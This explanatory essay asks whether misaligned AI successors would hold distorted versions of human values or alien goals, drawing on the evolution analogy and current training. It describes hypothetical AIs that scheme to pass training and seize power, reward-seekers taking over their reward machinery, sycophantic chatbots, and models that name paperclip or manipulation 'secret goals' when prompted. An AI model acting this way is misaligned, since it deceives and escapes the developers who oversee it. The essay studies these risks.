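# Would misaligned AI successors have near-miss goals or alien goals?

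## What are near-miss goals and alien goals?

A misaligned successor is an AI that has taken control of the future of the civilization that built it and has goals its creators didn't intend. Such an AI might fill its region of space with a distorted version of what its creators cared about, or with something that would have meant nothing to them. Writers on AI risk disagree about which is more likely. Nobody has observed a misaligned successor, so the evidence comes from humans, the only species known to have built AI, and from the AI systems of the past few years. Any claim about successors on other planets is an extrapolation from those two cases.

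The goals at issue are terminal goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An AI with almost any ambitious terminal goal has a use for money, computing power and control over its own future, so two AIs that both seek power may have nothing else in common. Their terminal goals determine what they do with that power. Saying that an AI "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings, or even that a distinct part of its network holds the goal. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat a motivation as a way of predicting what an AI will do. In their sense, an AI seeks X if it tends to pick the actions that it expects to lead to X.

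### How developers train AI, and what training leaves open

Developers build today's leading systems in roughly three steps. The first is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. This teaches it far more than spelling and grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he is after the same job. To continue the story well, the network has to keep track of what each character believes and wants. In this way, it learns to simulate many characters, or personas.

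Next, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant. They show it conversations and adjust the network to make the answers they prefer more likely. The preferences may come from human raters, or from another AI model that grades answers against a written set of principles. Developers then reward the model for completing tasks. For example, the model attempts a programming problem, an automatic process scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to high scores. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, the score is the number of tests the code passes plus a rating from a "reward model", a second network that stands in for a human judge. These two steps, training the assistant and rewarding completed tasks, are together called post-training.

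All of this acts on what the AI does, and an AI can do the same thing for different reasons. *What Values May an AI Learn?* imagines a chatbot that earns reward when a human rater likes its answers. The chatbot might come to value saying what it believes to be true, or saying what the rater believes to be true. Both values produce the same answers when the rater is right. The second is about as easy for a network to learn, and it earns more reward when the rater is mistaken. The imagined chatbot learns its values from scratch, without the head start that human text gives real language models, so the example shows what could happen but is a poor forecast for any particular product.

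The coding agent raises the same difficulty with more at stake. One agent might want a high score. Another might want as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, and score well now so that developers release it and it can gain power later. A third might have no overall aim, only a mix of habits and small preferences that happens to fit the tasks. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that the best-scoring version of each would behave identically in training but could behave very differently after release. Developers can sometimes tell such agents apart. If they credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, an agent that wants reward should take the offer, while an agent that wants to survive into deployment should decline it to avoid detection. But that test distinguishes only two of many possible motives, and a sufficiently careful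 schemer passes it.

Developers also cannot count on training to favour the intended motive over others. If an AI can get more reward by ignoring its instructions than by following them, training discourages the motive to follow them. How strongly it does so is uncertain. Present models do not fully maximise reward in training, and much of their behaviour still follows the patterns of pretraining. An AI may also revise its goals by reflecting on them, and according to the follow-up, this might turn out to be the main influence. A successor's goals at takeover could therefore differ from those it had when training ended.

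### Two ends of a range

A near-miss goal consists of parts or distortions of the creators' values, while an alien goal has no recognisable relation to them. Many goals fall between these two extremes. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the risk of vast future suffering on the website Reducing Suffering, uses "near miss" for an attempt at alignment that almost succeeds, and contrasts it with the "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The term can mislead, because a near miss in an accident report is an event in which nobody got hurt, whereas a near miss in alignment is a failure that may cause a great deal of harm.

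Both terms describe an AI's goal relative to its creators' values, not human values in general. Suppose a species on another planet values something humans would find baffling, and builds an AI that pursues a slightly distorted version of it. That AI has a near-miss goal because its goal is close to what its creators value.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns against calling an AI alien merely because its behaviour comes from a tangle of circuits and rules of thumb, since human behaviour does too. He would instead judge by how far its overall pattern of behaviour departs from a human one. By that standard, he finds the evidence from current models mixed. Their misbehaviour has mostly served aims a person can understand, such as finishing the task or avoiding harm, but he thinks it quite plausible that a full understanding of their motives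 would reveal something strange.

### Close in origin, content or outcome

A goal can be close to its creators' values in three ways. It is close in origin if it grew out of the creators' culture, judgements or writings. It is close in content if it is about the same things as their values. It is close in outcome to the extent that the world would be good by the creators' standards if the AI got everything it wanted. Four imagined successors to humanity show how a goal can be close in one of these ways but not in another.

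| What the AI wants | Origin | Content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who look pleased | Near: raters' approval | Near: a fragment of caring about happiness | Far |
| Its own reward signal | Near: a score that people designed | Far: a number in a machine | Far |
| Paperclips | Near: human stories about AI | Far: a human object, but nobody's terminal goal | Far |
| A pattern no human has a word for | Mixed: human feedback, plus quirks of the network | Far | Probably far |

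The AI that wants people to look pleased has learned a proxy, a feature that accompanied the intended goal during training and that an AI can pursue in its place. The toy chatbot in *What Values May an AI Learn?* has an early version of this proxy, a high value on user replies that contain "great" or "amazing". This is close to a human value because people care about one another's pleasure, but it leaves out the other things that make pleasure worth having, such as having something to be pleased about. A powerful enough AI could force people to smile, or manufacture creatures that smile more readily than people do.

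Reward is harder to classify as a near-miss or alien goal. People built the reward signal to express their judgement, so an AI that seeks it could be described as caring indirectly about human approval. But if the AI wants the signal itself, it doesn't need the approval, and seizing the machinery that issues the signal would serve it better. Mallen and Shlegeris regard reward-seeking AIs as in one sense more controllable than schemers, because they are somewhat likely to keep responding to whatever the training process favours. This advantage lasts only while people run that process, and a misaligned successor has by definition taken it over.

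An AI could pick up a goal that looks alien, such as making paperclips, from human writing. The paperclip maximizer dates from 2003, when both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom wrote about it, and it has since become a stock figure in discussions of AI. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 the opening words of a private train of thought, which said that it must not reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded such a goal, and suggest that the model filled the gap with a familiar character from the text it was trained on.

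That was a single completion, but *What secret goals does Claude think it has?* reports a rerun with 100 completions for each of two models. Paperclips appeared in 13% of the answers from Opus 4 and 18% of those from its successor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4 more often gave silly goals, such as turning things into cheese, while the largest group of answers from Opus 4.5, at 38%, concerned manipulation and power. Opus 4.5 also retracted the goal in 58% of its answers, compared with 4% for Opus 4. Since the prompt presupposes a secret goal, these results are weak evidence about what either model pursues. They do suggest that a language model draws on human writing when it has to supply a goal for an AI character.

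The purest alien goal is a nameless pattern, one that corresponds to no human concept. *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes how a network could acquire such a goal by latching on to a messy mixture of features that happen to predict reward. Among the options available in training, the helpful answer ranks highest by this mixture. If the AI could rearrange a galaxy, something else would rank highest, perhaps endless text-like exchanges that faintly resemble people solving a problem together. The post presents this example as a guess. It also says that a messy mixture might be close enough to the intended values that only some of the value is lost.

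The last column of the table is "far" in almost every row because it is based on value fragility, the contested claim that strongly optimising a slightly wrong goal yields a world worth almost nothing by the original values. Even if that claim is true, a goal closer in content to human values can lead to a worse outcome. Tomasik imagines an AI with a perfect representation of human values except for a minus sign in front. It would build the worst world humans can conceive of, which would be much worse than a galaxy of paperclips. He calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic.

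### What disputants mean by "alien"

Much of the public argument conflates these senses. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that future AIs are "literally our descendants" and that it is a mistake to fear them as invading aliens. He starts from origin, counting as "genes" whatever codes for behaviour, including culture. He then moves to content, saying that people are now passing on to AIs such things as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, which those AIs will tend to pass on in turn. Carlsmith objects to a similar step in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, arguing that Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that people train to fit into the human economy to AIs with values relevantly like human ones. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since the AI in the paperclip case also has a human origin but does not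 value friendship.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts AIs with "strange and alien preferences", care most about the outcome. On the book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* denies that alignment is a single scale on which an AI could be 95 percent nice. An AI might develop something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature, which observers might call humane, and still keep only an edited version of humanity that better suited its tastes. So Yudkowsky and Soares can grant that an AI's goals may be quite close to human ones in content without giving up their conclusion. Hanson objects in his review of the book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, that if change under selection or training is enough to make the future worthless, the same reasoning condemns humanity's biological and cultural descendants.

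Carlsmith shows that the book's argument depends little on the word "alien". The steps to catastrophe stay the same if "strange alien drives" is replaced with "motivations that aren't exactly right". For someone who worries only about whether humanity loses everything, it may not matter much whether a successor's goal is a near miss or alien.

### Why the question arises for acausal trade

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to know what a misaligned successor would value, including the few people who study acausal trade. *Acausal trade*, on the forum LessWrong, defines this as a trade in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, although they cannot communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Andrew Critch gives a simple case in *Acausal normalcy*. One civilization cares about animal welfare and another about beautiful paperclips,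 so the first makes some paperclips and the second gives some animals happy lives. Decision theorists dispute whether it is rational to act on such reasoning. If it is, a trader has to guess its partners' values from general knowledge of how minds acquire values. Critch recommends estimating what distant civilizations value overall rather than focusing on a single partner. If some of those civilizations have lost control to their own AIs, the estimate has to include misaligned successors. Near-miss successors would want things related to what evolved species want, but a trader would have little basis for guessing what alien ones want.

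Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* divides possible partners into humans, evolved aliens and misaligned AIs. (ECL, evidential cooperation in large worlds, is the proposal to benefit distant agents' values because doing so is evidence that similar agents will benefit yours.) Finnveden calls an AI misaligned if its values are "very different from what was intended" by its original, evolved creators. An AI that faithfully serves a species with bizarre values is therefore aligned, and it needs no separate category because it shares that species' values. If "very different" refers to the content of the values, the three groups leave out near-miss successors, whose values differ from their creators' but not by much. Finnveden uses the groups to work out what ECL recommends and doesn't claim that near misses are rare. But anyone who adopts his definition and then asks what misaligned AIs value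 has already assumed that their goals are closer to alien goals than to near misses.

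## Are human goals a near miss of evolution's objective, or alien to it?

A long-running argument about the goals of AI draws an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and it produced human brains because those brains helped to spread them. Yet hardly anyone regards spreading their genes as the purpose of life. If human goals are alien to what selection favoured, that is some reason to expect an AI's goals to be alien to what its training favoured, and if they are a near miss, that is some reason to expect a near miss from AI too. "Evolution's objective" is a figure of speech, since natural selection has no intentions, and in this debate it usually means inclusive genetic fitness.

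### Inclusive fitness and the drives that served it

In the simplest sense, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves. Inclusive genetic fitness also counts the organism's effect on the offspring of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. The biologist William Hamilton set out the idea in 1964 to explain why animals help their kin. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a gene for helping a relative when

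rB > C

C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring. The remaining term, r, is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of the same gene through shared descent. Whichever parent gave you a gene had a one-in-two chance of passing the same copy to your sister, so for a full sibling r = 1/2, and selection favors helping when the benefit is more than twice the cost. Suppose you have one fewer child because you helped your sister. Your genes gain overall if she can then raise three more children, who are equivalent to one and a half of your own, but not if she can raise only one more, who is equivalent to half. For a first cousin, r is 1/8, so the benefit has to be more than eight times the cost.

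Relatedness depends on the genetic variation that two animals share within a population that breeds together, not on the fraction of all their DNA they have in common. Genes that everyone already carries don't count because they can't become more common. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, points out that chimpanzees share 95 percent of your genes, while your sister counts as only half related to you. This kind of reasoning helps biologists explain species in which some members never reproduce, which Rubin (2024) uses to introduce the subject in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*.

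None of these animals has to understand the rule. Ancestral brains had no concept of a gene, so selection could not have given them a wish to spread genes. It favoured desires for more immediate things that tended to spread them. Hungry people looked for rich food and survived. Lust led to pregnancies, love of kin kept children alive, and people who cared about their status gained allies and mates. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby built evolutionary psychology around this distinction. They explained behaviour by specialised adaptations for dealing with food, mates and relatives, and rejected the idea that people have a general drive to maximise fitness.

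The taste for sugar is a good example because we can trace its genetic history. According to the magazine Sapiens, the genes behind it go back hundreds of millions of years and turn up in monkeys, cattle, bats and lizards, but many carnivores, which gain little from tasting sugar, have only broken copies. The taste persisted where it led animals to energy. Humans kept it but found ways to satisfy it without the energy. *There is way too much serendipity*, an essay on accidental discoveries, recounts how a chemist found saccharin by eating bread with unwashed hands. Sucralose came from a deliberate search among slightly modified sugar molecules. Contraception similarly lets people satisfy lust without reproducing.

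In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, Soares compares two theories of what ancestral humans cared about. On the first, they care about reproduction itself, and will compete for places in sperm banks as fiercely as they compete for higher education. On the second, they care about things that happen to lead to reproduction, and will invent birth control once they can. Both theories predict that cleverer humans in the ancestral environment would leave more children, so observing this would not have shown which theory was right. The second proved right once the technology existed. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and birth rates in many rich countries have fallen below the level that keeps a population stable.

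### The ice cream argument

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ("You Don't Get What You Train For"), arguing that nobody could have predicted human tastes from the process that produced them. In their example, aliens study our ancestors on the savannah and learn that these apes need salt, as well as energy, which fat and sugar supply. The aliens could infer that the apes' descendants will like something fatty, sweet and salty. But that description fits bear fat with honey and salt flakes at least as well as it fits ice cream, which people make by the ton.

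Sucralose would have been even harder to foresee, since it tastes sweet and provides no energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) also describes the book's example of the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and slows its escape. By analogy, someone who knew in detail how developers trained an AI still wouldn't know what it would do with control of the future.

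In November 2025 a blogger at Inkhaven, a writing residency in California, made the aliens' snack to see how it tasted. The blogger added honey and salt flakes to rendered bear fat and served it on bread and crackers to about ten people. Six of them filled in a survey, rating both the bear fat and ice cream 8.5 out of ten on average. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one liked them equally.

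The blogger admitted that this was a weak taste test. The guests had chosen to come, the snack was a novelty made with expensive honey, and they compared it with ice cream from memory. Yudkowsky asked why, if the snack was so good, nobody was betting on its commercial success. The blogger replied that bears are wild and hard to farm, and conceded that knowing what people would enjoy is not enough to know what they will mass-produce. One commenter thought an alien could have predicted that too, because five minutes of thinking about farming would have ruled out bears and led it to cream and plant sugar. Others answered that ice cream is much easier to explain once you know about it.

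The argument is ambiguous about how specific the aliens' prediction has to be. It fails if they have to name the product, but "something fatty, sweet and salty" was right about the kind of thing people would like. A successor whose goals were that predictable would have near-miss goals, even if nobody could predict the details. Those details may still matter a great deal to the outcome, because an AI with control of the future would build the specific thing it liked best.

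Some failures may be predictable too. Commenting on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Falk Lieder argued that ice cream, sucralose and contraception follow a pattern. A limited mind needs detectors for useful subgoals, such as finding energy, and those detectors check only a few features, so anything new with those features will set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that this works for simple cases but not for poetry, chess, comedy or monasticism, which are common and seem to have a far more complicated relation to any such detector. Both points seem right. Lieder's pattern covers the appetites fairly well but would be little help in forecasting the rest of human culture from natural selection.

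Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness is among the things a forecaster would have missed. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the book's website, they suggest that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, and that the simulated feelings leaked into their own. This would explain why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their own toe. They acknowledge that this account is a guess. They also imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, and who evolved exact kinship instincts that in effect follow Hamilton's rule, caring about one individual at 50 percent and another at 12.5 percent. The aliens' goals would be closer in content to inclusive fitness than human goals are, and most people would probably like them less.

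### Would anyone choose fitness?

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) tests the gap more directly by asking what people would accept. He starts with a mild offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that uses mechanical reasoning to serve the same survival purpose better. If you worry that potential mates would find you dull, the offer includes making you more attractive by exactly enough to compensate. Someone who wanted only fitness would agree at once.

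In a more extreme version of the offer, somebody will kill you and replace you with an entity made from your atoms, which will do as much as those atoms can to maximise your inclusive genetic fitness. A true fitness maximiser would consider this close to the best offer imaginable, but Soares expects you to find it abhorrent. He objects more to the replacement's goal than to dying. If the replacement were instead going to pursue his own values, as they would be after ideal reflection, he would gladly accept, partly because he would expect it to bring him back before long.

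Soares also asks parents whether they fundamentally care that their children have genomes, and whether moving the children from flesh to silicon would destroy almost everything of value. He assumes most people would go on loving them. He reports no survey, and people's answers to such strange offers may be poor evidence of what they would do. But the case is extreme enough that the argument doesn't need precise evidence, and probably few parents would say the move would destroy almost everything of value.

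Shoshannah Tekofsky objected in the comments that some people do optimise for offspring. Some men go to great lengths to donate sperm, and a few fertility doctors have committed crimes to father more children. These cases show that people can have a strong drive to reproduce, but they also suggest that this drive rarely overrides everything else.

### Does a population of billions count as success?

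Jacob Cannell thinks critics have been looking at the wrong thing, and *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) instead measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. What individual people think about when they eat or have sex doesn't change that score, and Cannell regards a brain that consciously calculated its fitness as a bad design anyway.

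Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to break the link between brains and reproduction, some species should have become clever, lost interest in having young and died out, leaving ruined cities for us to find. We have found none. He allows that this evidence is biased, since nobody would be here to discuss it if our own ancestors had failed in this way. He thinks evolution has a further safeguard, because if too many people stopped having children, the genes of those who consciously want them would become more common.

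The main objection, from a critic who posts as TekhneMakre, is that selection within a species raises a gene's share of the gene pool, not its total number of copies. If a gene's carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, the gene will spread until everyone has it, even if each copy slightly reduces everybody's offspring and the species then dies out. Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans count as a success on any reasonable measure.

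TekhneMakre has the better account of how selection within a species works. But shares of a gene pool always add up to one, so one person's genes can gain only if someone else's lose, and neither side can use this standard to say whether humanity as a whole has succeeded or failed. Population size can be used to judge the whole species, but it is not what selection within the species was increasing. Cannell's evidence supports a more modest claim, that human intelligence hasn't so far led to the collapse of human reproduction.

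In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre argues that people invented farming and medicine for their own reasons, and that the power these inventions gave them has, for now, led to more people. Almost any agent would seek that kind of power, so it reveals little about terminal goals. TekhneMakre thinks we can learn what humans want only from what they do once they no longer need to be practical, and predicts that they will then score very low on fitness. Cannell considers this circular because it treats a forecast of failure as evidence of failure. But the forecast is based on what people say they want now and what they already turn down.

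Cannell also argues in the dialogue that a large population can be well aligned even when most of its members aren't, because their differences average out. He then imagines a medieval person who suddenly takes over the world by magic, and gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that the world this person made would still score reasonably well on inclusive fitness. This is a guess about an imaginary case, but it means that even Cannell, who thinks evolution solved alignment, concedes a 10 to 50 percent chance of failure. A single AI that has taken over a civilization also resembles this case more than it resembles the growth of the human population.

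In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace defends humanity's record on broader grounds. She suggests that selection favours existence, whether of genes, ideas or rocks, and that a species with a fair chance of reaching other galaxies is doing astonishingly well at existing. Commenters replied that selection can favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction, and that nearly any ambitious agent would try to survive and expand. A successor that filled the galaxy with paperclips would also be a great success on Grace's measure, so the measure doesn't distinguish a near miss from an alien goal.

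### Was fitness ever the target?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala rejects the assumption that evolution optimised humans for fitness. He gives the example of someone who breeds moths for a pale colour. Each copy of the pale version of a gene leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the dark version leaves 32.5. These numbers are fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths. But the breeder is selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to describe the aim as fitness.

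Sotala thinks the same holds in nature. Selection favoured dark peppered moths in England when factory soot blackened the cities, and pale ones again when the air cleared. "Fitness" was the name for whichever colour was spreading. In humans, selection favoured many separate traits, including desires to have sex, to have children and to look after children, each for its own sake. Humans still have all of these desires, so on Sotala's account they have kept the goals that selection gave them.

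Sotala also doubts that contraception caused a sudden break from evolution's objective. Human parents have always weighed children against other things. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Sotala cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern people to forager habits. He also cites a 2022 study in which 22 percent of those polled neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78 percent had children or wanted them.

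In the fullest reply to Sotala, the critic accepts most of these facts but disputes their implications. A breeder can choose pale moths and then make sure they survive, whereas in nature soot changed which moths survived, and the population's colour changed as a result. The critic argues that survival and reproduction can reasonably be called the objective because all the episodes of selection have them in common. The critic also points out that the argument from evolution never required people to acquire new drives, only that their old drives have different effects in a new environment.

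In response, Sotala separated two versions of the argument. He accepted that a drive will keep operating after it loses the effect that made selection favour it, and that an AI's drives could do the same. He rejected the stronger claim that human behaviour has become practically unrecognisable and that we should therefore expect the same of an AI. When the critic mentioned the eradication of smallpox, which no ancestral human could have attempted, Sotala answered that ancient people would have understood the motive because they hated disease too. This is a convincing point about how stable human values have been, but it compares people with their ancestors and leaves open how close the values of either are to fitness.

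### Close in content, far in outcome

Human goals began close to what selection favoured. The basic drives evolved because they helped genes spread, although culture has since reworked them. Yudkowsky and Soares point, for example, to the belief that all people have equal moral worth, which they trace partly to Christian teaching about souls.

Whether the content of human goals is a near miss or alien depends on how one describes evolution's objective. If the objective is only to spread one's genes, human goals look alien, because almost nobody has a terminal goal about the frequency of their genes. But people do want to stay alive, have sex, raise children and help their relatives, and these were the main ways their ancestors' genes spread. People want these things as ends, although they evolved as means to fitness. If the objective includes these means, human goals are a near miss, though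 some, such as chess and monasticism, are further from the objective. This broader description seems better because it distinguishes a parent who loves a child without caring about its genome from a creature that cares only about paperclips.

Outcome is the hardest to judge, because no single world would be best by evolution's standard. A world filled with copies of your genes would be a disaster for mine. With the power they have had so far, people have produced a very large population, though one well below what they could have reached if they had tried. Extrapolating to unlimited power suggests they would miss evolution's objective by a wide margin. TekhneMakre is revolted by the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre, and hopes that people will one day stop depending on DNA. If people moved their minds into computers, the number of human DNA molecules could fall to zero.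 A commenter on Grace's post observed that we can't tell from the history of selection whether that would be a failure, because that history fits "make more DNA" and "make more of whatever does DNA's job" equally well.

An AI whose goals were related to human values as human goals are to genetic fitness might therefore care about recognisable things and still make a world that people would hate. Soares believes it would, but he calls this more controversial than the separate claim that humans don't maximise fitness. The human record also supports it less well, because people have already turned down many chances to spread their genes, but nobody has yet had enough power to show what they would build instead.

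## Does training an AI resemble evolution closely enough for the human case to count as evidence?

Humans are the only known product of natural selection that can work out what it selected for and see that they want something else. This is evidence about AI only if the parts of evolution correspond to parts of AI training. The usual mapping pairs natural selection with gradient descent, the genome with the neural network's weights, inclusive genetic fitness with reward, and human beings with the trained AI. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network does, and gradient descent is the algorithm that trains it. After each batch of examples, gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's score, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it.

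In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the analogy between evolution and training to forecast what an AI office worker might want if developers reward it for completing tasks and penalise it for mistakes. Selection for reproduction left humans with many drives that only roughly serve reproduction, so Alexander expects the AI to have something like a drive to do office work well, mixed with vague reflexes and subgoals that tend toward the same end, a combination that would count as a near miss.

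Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same mapping but reach a much stranger forecast. *IABIED Book Review*, which presents their book's arguments alongside those of its critics, describes their example of Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to delight its users so that they keep paying. They ask what would be to delighted users as zero-calorie sweetener is to sugar, and suggest that a powerful Mink might most enjoy conversations made of gibberish, with puppets in place of people. Even if we accept the mapping, it can apparently support either forecast.

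The pairing of fitness with reward looks doubtful. In Sotala's example, a moth breeder selects for paleness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection is. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he concludes that, to the extent the analogy holds, AIs should be more likely to do just what they were selected for. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar point about dogs. Breeders wanted certain behaviour in the settings where people kept dogs, so a dog with no interest in maximising its fitness hasn't failed them. By the same reasoning, an AI with no interest in its reward signal hasn't failed its developers as long as it cares about the things they rewarded.

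### Designing a learner and training one

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that evolution and AI training act on different things. A genome specifies a brain that can learn and some things that brain finds rewarding, but it doesn't contain what the person goes on to learn from experience. Natural selection can only make some genomes more common than others, once a generation, according to how well their owners reproduced. Gradient descent directly changes the connections that produce the AI's behaviour.

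Pope estimates roughly that one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes, assuming the brain updates twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. He uses this mainly to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly once culture let each generation pass on what it had learned, but he thinks it also explains why human values have so little to do with fitness. He argues that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build a learner whose own rewards don't include human values, give it billions of times more optimising power than the process that built it, and then let it run unsupervised. Pope compares this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers can learn almost nothing from the explosions.

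On this view, the genome corresponds to the choices developers make before training starts, and training corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning.

| In human history | In the evolution argument | In the comparison with one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers choosing a design |
| Genome | The network's weights | The network's layout, learning algorithm and reward function |
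| One person's learning | Anything the AI learns after training | Gradient descent |

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could reliably make an adult want something as abstract as genetic fitness, regardless of upbringing. Evolution's failure to produce such a genome therefore suggests that developers would also fail if they chose only an AI's architecture and learning settings, which nobody is proposing to do. Some defenders of the analogy reply that, under simplifying assumptions, small random mutations followed by selection approximate a step of gradient descent. Even if they do, this doesn't address the objection that evolution adjusts the genome that builds a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts the AI's network directly.

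Pope also objects that the argument treats the savannah as training and the modern world as deployment, when a trained AI is put to use. Nobody alive today grew up on the ancestral savannah, so he describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs that began from much the same design but learned from different data. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that people like ice cream because they have eaten it and their brains rewarded them, so a developer who doesn't want an AI to acquire such a taste can avoid rewarding the behavior that leads to it.

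This explains how a person comes to like ice cream but not why the brain finds it rewarding. That depends on the detectors Lieder described, whose environment was new even if the person's wasn't. *IABIED Book Review* finds a similar arrangement in AI training. Developers first train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then use that model to train the AI. The reviewer likens the first step to evolution, which set what brains find rewarding, and the second to a lifetime of learning under those rewards.

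Training an AI resembles evolution only to a limited extent. A reward model learns from human judgements about the behaviour that developers want, whereas nothing in the brain's reward system refers to genetic fitness. Developers can also see how the AI earns high scores from the reward model and collect new judgements in response, while selection made only small corrections, one generation at a time. The likeness does show that an AI can learn to satisfy a stand-in for human judgement, as people satisfy a stand-in for nutrition.

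Future AI may also come closer to meeting Pope's conditions. One reader suggested that extremely long chains of reasoning on hard problems already nearly meet them. An AI that kept learning by itself after its release would come closer still, because its goals would depend partly on learning that its developers hadn't supervised. The human case would be more informative about a successor that had spent years learning this way than about a chatbot whose weights stay fixed after training.

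### Knowing what the trainer wants

Selection could not give ancestral humans the goal of genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith argues that language models are different, because they have to learn early on what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" to predict human text. Later training can then build motives out of these concepts, and Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to structure the model's goals.

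But knowing what people value is different from valuing it, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to understand future AI, illustrates this in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Suppose you see Ahmed standing in a queue, and you learn that he wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. None of this gives you a reason to join the queue unless you already like ice cream. Similarly, hunters think about what an animal wants so that they can kill it.

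Byrnes doesn't think this describes today's language models very well. When the next letter in the pretraining text is "a", the model becomes more likely to produce an "a" in that position, so what it observes turns directly into what it does. People imitate one another only when something makes them want to. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up than if someone you despise does. A language model can therefore pick up kind behaviour from kind text without needing a reason to be kind. Byrnes expects AI that learns its desires from reward to replace these models, and the reply to Carlsmith would apply fully to that kind of AI.

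People now have the concept of inclusive fitness, but hardly anyone has adopted it as a goal. This is only weak support for the reply, because people learned the concept after their drives had formed, and nothing in their brains rewards them for acting on it. Their case is a poor test of what happens when a learner has the relevant concept from the start and its trainer rewards behaviour that fits it. A closer parallel would be a child who learns what honesty is while adults praise honesty. Some such children become honest, and others learn to avoid getting caught.

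*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* gives an example from chatbots. A model can recognise that a distressed user has an irrational belief, and developers can train it to gently question that belief. The most common failure is that the model recognises the belief as irrational but endorses it anyway, because training also rewarded it for being pleasant to talk to, and that motive outweighs the motive to question the belief.

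Carlsmith's point may therefore be better evidence of how an AI would go wrong than of whether it would. A model that has the concept of honesty also has the concepts of flattery, high scores and looking honest, and training could attach its motives to any of these proxies, all of which people can name. Evolution had no ready-made concepts to draw on, but if models do tend to build their goals from human ones, the models that miss the intended goal should have near-miss goals more often than goals nobody could name.

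### Breeding for friendliness

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that even a crude attempt to train an AI to care about something would do better than evolution did, because developers would try to foresee how the AI might go wrong. They would include situations in which the intended goal conflicts with likely rival goals, and others in which the AI seems to be unobserved. They would also look for signs of what it was thinking, and could use another AI nearly as capable to help supervise it.

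In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano suggests that animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection. If somebody bred humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction from those in charge, he thinks they would quite likely stay that way across the range of ways that people behave today. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the programme at every stage, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities. He has also argued that developers have an easier target than evolution had in the usual account, because docility is simpler to breed for than devotion to a precise and complicated goal.

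Nobody has tried this on people, but dogs are a rough equivalent. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, thousands of years beside humans have given dogs lower resting levels of stress hormone than wolves, smaller adrenal glands and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay's example of a superintelligent dog is less reassuring. Such a dog might replace humans with ideal owners who loved it and played with it better than any human could, and might alter or kill the original humans in the process. The example is speculative, but it illustrates a near-miss goal well, because the dog would want affection, play and company, which people also value.

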